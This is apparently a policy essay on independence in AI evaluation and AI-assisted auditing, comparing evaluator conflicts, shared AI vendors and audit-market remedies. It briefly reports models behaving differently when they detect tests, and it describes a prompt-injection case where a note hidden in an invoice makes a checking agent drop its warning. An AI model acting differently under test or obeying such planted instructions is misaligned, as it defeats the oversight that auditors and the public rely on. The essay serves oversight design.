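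A ban on individuals would do less damage, because METR could send one team to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, as audit firms do when they audit competitors. But a small evaluator may not have enough experts for two teams. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limits its recruiting, especially because AI companies offer such high pay. The developers therefore compete for the people who might otherwise evaluate them, and an evaluator's staff may hope to work for a developer one day.

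### OpenAI and testing by a competitor

Stan reports that OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training. Early tests can find a fault before the company has spent heavily on the model and promised it to customers. Once the model is finished, the company has more reason to dispute a bad result.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also come close to agreeing to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A competitor has the necessary expertise, needs no fee, and has little reason to hide a rival's faults, but it may have a reason to exaggerate them. Two companies that test each other might also be lenient, because each knows that the other will soon publish a report on its models. An independent evaluator could use the results as leads and check whether the reported faults are real.

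### Government evaluators

A government can pay evaluators from taxes and give them a legal right of access, so the developer neither pays them nor decides whether they may return. But public bodies draw on some of the same experts who evaluate models for developers. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute, gives technical help to the European AI Office and belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency. If a government asks METR to help check a model that METR has already evaluated for its developer, the second check is not entirely independent of the first.

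Government testing can also be hard for outsiders to judge. Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US administration has an undisclosed framework for deciding which advanced models companies may release. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for details and received 132 pages of records, but Marcus says these revealed very little. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test could help a developer train a model to pass it. But an approval does little to reassure outsiders who don't know what a model had to do to pass.

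### What would an independent evaluator check?

The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Its letter cites early adoption by evaluators including METR and SecureBio. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has serious gaps:

- Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.
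- Evaluators must disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.
- It is too tolerant of ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- It cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of future access.

Bak-Coleman illustrates these risks with an invented evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves to found an evaluation group with money from their father's charity, and then receives a lucrative job offer from her during the evaluation. The example is exaggerated, but job offers and donors' investments are ordinary risks in a small field. A better standard could require evaluators to wait before joining a company they have evaluated, and could require donors to disclose their stakes. It could not guarantee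 evaluators future access, which only the developer or a law can do.

Even a completely independent evaluator would struggle to give the kind of opinion an auditor gives. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because the companies rarely make standard claims about risk that someone could clearly prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may report good scores on safety tests, but the model may have scored well because its training taught it to do well on them.

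Anthropic has acknowledged some of these difficulties to investors. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites warnings in the company's prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring does not cover every use of them. Anthropic also warned that it could lose track of its own processes because Claude writes most of its code. In that respect it is starting to resemble an AI-run organisation. Embedded evaluators who rely on what employees tell them may learn less as the employees know less.

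METR and Anthropic disagreed over the warning threshold after METR had seen extensive private data. An auditor and a company can usually settle a dispute by turning to an accounting rule, or at least argue about what the rule means. METR and Anthropic instead had to judge how much AI had sped up research, and METR thought the rate of improvement could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. With a range that wide, an evaluator could lean towards the developer's view without saying anything outsiders could disprove.

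## Which lessons from the audit market carry over to AI verifiers?

AI verifiers could adopt several of the many remedies regulators have tried for the shortage of independent auditors. Some will carry over better than others, because a company that supplies a model differs from a firm that signs an audit opinion.

### Where the comparison holds

The audit and AI model markets both have few suppliers. Three vendors receive 95 per cent of business spending on AI models through APIs, and the Big Four earn 98 per cent of FTSE 350 audit fees. Specialist evaluators of AI developers are scarce too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the non-profits and government institutes that test the safety of the most advanced AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but METR has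 at most 50 and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has about 20.

In both markets, most conflicts of interest come from ordinary business. Carillion compromised the independence of all four big firms by hiring them for different jobs. Similarly, an AI verifier becomes tied to a vendor when it buys the best model available, and so does an audit firm when it installs that model for clients.

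In both markets, one company's failure would also affect many others. If one of the Big Four collapsed, all its clients would need a new auditor at once. If a leading AI vendor discovered a serious flaw in its model, many organisations' records would be unreliable, and many of the verifiers that checked them would have used the same model.

However, a reporter and a verifier that use the same model are more like a company whose auditor also keeps its books than like two companies that share an auditor. Two companies that share an auditor seldom cause each other trouble, but here the same model is used to produce a figure and then to approve it. The self-review threat in the IESBA code is therefore a better guide to the problem than the number of firms in the market.

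### Where the comparison breaks down

An AI vendor supplies a tool but does not sign the audit opinion. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) states that the human auditor is always accountable, whatever AI the firm uses. Readers therefore still rely on an audit firm with a reputation to lose, which gives the auditor a reason to check the model's work but doesn't help the auditor notice an error the model has hidden. The division of responsibility between developer and audit firm is also unsettled. According to RPC's *The risks and rewards of AI*, the accountancy body ICAEW thinks that audit firms need to know where a developer's responsibilities end and their own begin, and that independent assurance over bought-in tools may be hard to get.

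Auditors and their clients already use the same spreadsheet software and borrow from the same banks without harm. The SEC relaxed its loan rule because many of the ties it banned could not affect an audit. Sharing is harmless if the shared thing can't change the auditor's conclusion, or if somebody would quickly notice a fault in it. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* lists current and potential uses of AI in audits, including checking arithmetic, summarising minutes, evaluating contracts and automating some audit procedures. An arithmetic checker is about as risky as shared spreadsheet software, because anyone can redo the sum. A tool that evaluates contracts is riskier, because a wrong evaluation can look just like a correct one.

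Changing a model can also be much quicker than changing an auditor. A new audit firm has to win a tender and learn the business, while a verifier that has already tested its methods on two vendors' models can switch between them in an afternoon. This lets it avoid a conflict of interest for a single client or task without the client having to change verifiers.

Finally, a model can be tested in ways that would be impractical for an audit firm. No regulator could give KPMG 140 sets of accounts with known errors and count how many it found. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) planted faults in 140 items of data to test CrossAudit, a tool in which one vendor's model checks work by another's. The AI auditor flagged 65 of the faults, a set of ordinary rules based on the data's documentation flagged 92, and the two together flagged 112. The AI raised false alarms on 2.9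 per cent of clean items.

Such tests are easy to misread because their results depend heavily on the instructions. When Dong asked the AI auditor to judge one step of a scientific program instead of the whole problem, the share of correct code it flagged fell from 69 to 36 per cent, but the share of faulty code it caught also fell, from 88 to 73 per cent. In another test, adding one sentence to the instructions raised the number of faulty programs it flagged from 10 to 25 out of 56. A regulator would therefore have to test the model with the instructions the verifier uses.

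People can take such tests too, at greater cost. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests hiding test cases among evaluators' ordinary work, an idea borrowed from forensic laboratories.

### How a shared model can be worse than a shared firm

A Big Four firm employs thousands of people who learned from different clients and often disagree. If one partner misunderstands a type of lease, the error affects that partner's clients, and a colleague may correct it. An AI model that gets the same type of lease wrong can repeat the error at every client on the same day.

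A shared model also gives fraudsters a single target. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, describe an AI agent that matches invoices to orders and reports anything unusual. A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent drops its warning. A second agent from the same model family, sent to check the first, will tend to follow the same instruction. The supplier could also buy access to the model and try different notes until one worked, which nobody can do with a human audit team.

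Shared training data can leave every model with the same gap. Cohen and colleagues analyse a rare group that makes up a share $p$ of all cases. The chance that a training set of $n$ examples contains none of them is

$$P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n$$

If one contract in 10,000 has an unusual clause, a training set of 10,000 contracts has a 37 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would require about 46,000 contracts. Leading models learn from far more text than this, but some clauses are also far rarer.

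Adding verifiers may not help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a measure from safety engineering, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. They start from a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent ones. If each judge misses 10 per cent of faults, their model implies that up to 4.6 per cent of all faults would get past every such judge, however many there were. Common causes would then account for up to 46 per cent of each judge's misses. Under an international safety standard, the expected share is 0.5 to 5 per cent for electronic systems that engineers have deliberately made different from one another.

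However, the 4.6 per cent is an upper limit. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same data also fit a model in which enough judges would catch every fault. Researchers would need to test panels of three or more judges to tell which model is right.

### Disclosing vendors

The cheapest remedy is to require reporters and verifiers to disclose which models they use. Without this, audit committees can't see when both sides use the same model, and verifiers can't avoid it. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that both sides record the model and version, the tools and safety filters around it, and where it runs. They want the record to cover what was actually running, and cite as an example a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules switched off.

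Disclosure costs little, but a public list would show fraudsters which model to practise evading. The details could go to the audit committee and the regulator instead. The audit record suggests that disclosure alone may not change behaviour. KPMG, for example, kept its share of British audit fees through years of weak published inspection results.

### A second verifier on another vendor's model

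The nearest equivalent of a joint audit is a second verifier built on a different vendor's model. It would catch errors specific to one model but not those that all models share.

In Dong's test on scientific code, a verifier from a different vendor caught more faults but also flagged more correct code. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the code. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read each piece eight times and flagged 73 per cent of the faulty pieces and 36 per cent of the correct ones. When Haiku checked its own code in the same way, it flagged about 26 per cent of the faulty pieces and 18 per cent of the correct ones. If 100 pieces in every 1,000 were faulty, Terra would catch 47 more faults than Haiku, but somebody would have to look at 397 flagged pieces instead of 188. The two models also differ in ability and settings, so the gap can't all be attributed to the change of vendor.

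In a test on general programs, a stronger model from Anthropic blocked only about 4 per cent of Haiku's faulty programs, while Terra blocked 30 per cent. When Dong counted every comment, not just those serious enough to block a program, the Anthropic model had commented on 59 per cent of the faulty programs and Terra on 35 per cent. The Anthropic model also commented on more of the correct programs, and some comments may have been unrelated to the fault. Still, it may have noticed more problems than Terra but treated fewer of them as serious, much like an auditor who finds an error but reports it as minor.

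Ordinary software can do some of the second verifier's work without any vendor's model. In Dong's tests, code that compared the numbers in each report with their sources caught all 49 reports with mismatches. It caught none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere, while the AI auditor flagged 23 of them. Those 25 resemble a careful fraud, in which the invoice, the ledger and the accounts all match, so a verifier needs both methods.

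In France, joint audits seem to have raised fees without clearly improving quality. Cost is a weaker objection for AI if one verifier runs two models, because no second firm has to learn the client's business. But then only one group of people decides what to report, whereas two separate firms could each report a problem that the other left out. French companies can also choose two Big Four firms as their joint auditors, which suggests that a rule requiring two AI verifiers should require them to use different models.

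### Vendor rotation

Auditor rotation is the least useful remedy to copy for AI verifiers. Companies rotate auditors mainly because people grow too trusting of clients they know well, and an AI model doesn't form personal relationships with a client's staff.

Rotation could even create overlaps. If the reporter always uses vendor A and the verifier rotates each year among vendors A, B and C, they will share a vendor one year in three, whereas a verifier that stayed with B would never share one with the reporter. Rotation would help a verifier that had always used A, but so would a single switch to B.

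A new model might find old errors that the previous one missed, but the verifier can get that benefit more cheaply by running a sample of last year's records through a second model. In auditing, mandatory rotation mostly moved clients around the same four firms and sometimes left them with less choice. A change in the reporter's system would be a better trigger than a fixed schedule. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an assessment should lapse when the system it covers changes materially. The verifier could check for a vendor overlap at the same time.

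### Limits on commercial ties

A limit on commercial ties would restrict what a verifier earns from the organisation it checks or from that organisation's AI vendor. This would address the temptation to keep quiet, but not shared blind spots. The CMA quoted a commentator who said that Arthur Andersen had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. For similar reasons, Kalkar and colleagues would bar verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

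Fee limits are harder to apply to specialist evaluators because there are few leading AI developers. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. A firm that only evaluated AI developers would need at least seven paying clients to keep each one at or below 15 per cent, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10 per cent. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold.

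They would also relax some personal rules. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the company under audit, but other team members could if they disclosed it. If a long waiting period would exclude too many former employees of AI companies, they could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. These exceptions are reasonable in a field with a few hundred specialists, provided they expire as the field grows.

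Limits on verifiers' other business with AI vendors should be set carefully. When invited Big Four firms did not bid for FTSE 350 audits, by far the most common reason was their other work for the company. If AI verifiers had to give up all business with the leading vendors, some would probably give up verification instead.

### A publicly run fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that companies must pay into by law. A public or independent body would decide which verifiers are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay one for each job, so companies could not pick a lenient verifier. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto.

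The PCAOB is a partial precedent for the scheme, since American public companies fund it through compulsory fees. But it spends the money on overseeing auditors, and companies still hire their own auditors. Voluntary funds are weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts, but the board still depends on Meta for further money. Brundage and colleagues also discuss payment by insurers, which have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. They found little evidence on how well any of the alternatives work, and did not recommend one.

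The drawbacks of a fund would include the fee, a new bureaucracy and dependence on one administrator's judgement. In Britain, the CMA said the government could consider an independent body to appoint auditors if milder measures failed. A fund also wouldn't solve the vendor problem unless its rules covered it, because publicly paid verifiers would still buy their models from the same few companies. It could help by paying for tools that run on open-weight models, which would give smaller verifiers an alternative.

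### How strict should a ban on shared vendors be?

The most obvious rule would ban a verifier from checking any organisation that shares its AI vendor. In a small market, this could leave many organisations with no verifier.

Suppose there are four large verifiers. Three use the reporter's vendor, the fourth uses another, and each has an independent 40 per cent chance of some other conflict. Without a vendor rule, the reporter has no eligible verifier only if all four have such conflicts, a chance of 0.4⁴, or 2.6 per cent. With a strict ban on sharing the reporter's vendor, only the fourth verifier can qualify, so the chance of having no eligible verifier rises to 40 per cent. If two of the four used a different vendor, it would be 16 per cent.

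Reporters that use less popular vendors would have more verifiers to choose from. Suppose three of the four verifiers use Anthropic and the fourth uses OpenAI, and reporters are split among vendors in line with 2026 shares of API spending. The chance of having no eligible verifier would be 40 per cent for reporters on Anthropic, 6.4 per cent for those on OpenAI and 2.6 per cent for the rest. The average across all reporters would be about 24 per cent, with most of the harm falling on those that use the market leader.

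A strict ban could also reduce the number of errors that verifiers catch. The next table uses the earlier results for small models, in which a verifier caught 54 of every 100 errors if its model differed from the reporter's and 29 if it was the same. As in the earlier example, three of the four verifiers use the reporter's vendor. The table assumes that a reporter with no eligible verifier goes unchecked.

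| Rule | Reporters with no eligible verifier | Errors caught, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and the reporter picks any eligible verifier at random | 2.6% | 34 |
| Strict ban on verifiers that use the reporter's vendor | 40% | 32 |
| The reporter must pick a verifier with another vendor if one is eligible | 2.6% | 43 |
| Any eligible verifier, but it must use another vendor's model for this client | 2.6% | 53 |

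In this example, verifiers catch slightly fewer errors under the strict ban than with no rule. The ban would do better only if a verifier with the same model caught fewer than about 26 errors in 100. The figures come from small models and invented conflict rates, but the two best rules are likely to keep their order whenever verifiers can switch models easily. The last rule works best because it applies to the model used for the job rather than to the whole firm, an option auditing never had.

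Another argument for the strict ban, not shown in the table, is that a weak check can be worse than none if readers trust it too much. Readers can see that a reporter with no verifier is unchecked, but a reporter whose verifier uses the same model can show them a clean opinion. Disclosure can reduce this danger, because readers can discount the opinion if it states that both sides relied on the same model and for which judgements.

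Some verifiers couldn't follow the last rule. Small firms may not be able to afford testing their methods on two models, and an evaluator working inside an AI developer may be limited to that developer's model or an open-weight one. The rule could exclude routine uses such as arithmetic.

In Tieman and Markou's comparison, even the least similar pairs of models shared more wrong answers than chance would predict. The rule should therefore also require verifiers to test their second model on planted errors, including errors the reporter's model is known to miss.

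### Who has proposed a rule on shared vendors?

No regulator or standard-setter appears to have proposed requiring verifiers to avoid the reporter's AI vendor. The most direct proposal, published by Ghanem and Al-Bander in September 2026, would grade each audit of an AI agent from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the two sides share, and how hard the evidence would be to falsify. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. They grade shared technology, which they call the "substrate", as follows:

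| Grade | What the auditor's AI shares with the system it audits |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same model family and version, instructions, safety filters, tools and hosting |
| 1 | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider; the model family, vendor and tools differ |
| 3 | No AI component, with separate access to the data and either several vendors' models or ordinary code doing the checks |

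If either side won't disclose its technology, the audit can score at most 1 on this scale. An auditor appointed by a regulator would get an overall grade of 0 if it ran the same model as the audited system or relied on that system's own account of what it did.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also used their model to compare different arrangements. An outside firm that used the audited system's model family would expose 8.9 per cent of the faults the system had missed, for the kinds of fault it handled worst. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records would expose 51.6 per cent. To get these figures, they assumed that common causes explain 90 per cent of misses when both sides use the same model family, and that an internal team reports 60 per cent of what it finds. If different technology is assumed to help less, the internal team's figure falls to 30.6 per cent. Nobody has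 yet measured these rates in real audits.

The calculation also shows a weakness in fixed thresholds. The internal team gets a grade of 1 because it works for the organisation it audits, so it falls below the suggested minimum of 2 for high-risk systems. Yet an audit that just meets that minimum exposes only 45.8 per cent under the main assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat their minimums as provisional and want auditors to publish all three grades.

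They argue that existing rules mostly concern who controls the auditor. The international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006, requires impartiality but does not cover shared models. The EU AI Act's rules on outside assessment and New York City's law on audits of hiring software don't cover them either. Britain's AI Risk Management Toolkit, published in September 2026, suggests testing by people independent of the project team, but these testers could still use the project's own model.

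Judging by Kalkar and colleagues' summary, new American laws also focus on expertise and financial independence. California will designate qualified verifiers but does not require anyone to hire them. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to have annual audits by competent outside auditors who are financially independent of them. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months. Mandatory audits will increase demand for verifiers when few exist, making any strict rule on vendors harder to meet.

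The accountancy profession's international ethics code now addresses self-review and commercial dependencies that arise from technology in work for audit clients, according to ICAS's *IESBA issues snapshot on the ethical implications of using technology, including AI*. IESBA has decided not to change the code further for now.

At least one working product, CrossAudit, already enforces a ban on same-vendor checking. It will not run if a user names the same vendor for the model that writes and the model that checks. If the user doesn't name the writer's vendor, it runs anyway and records on the receipt that it could not confirm independence. Dong deliberately left the writer's vendor unnamed to test models from the same vendor, and anyone who wanted to avoid the ban could do the same. The ban therefore works only if whoever relies on the audit reads the receipt.
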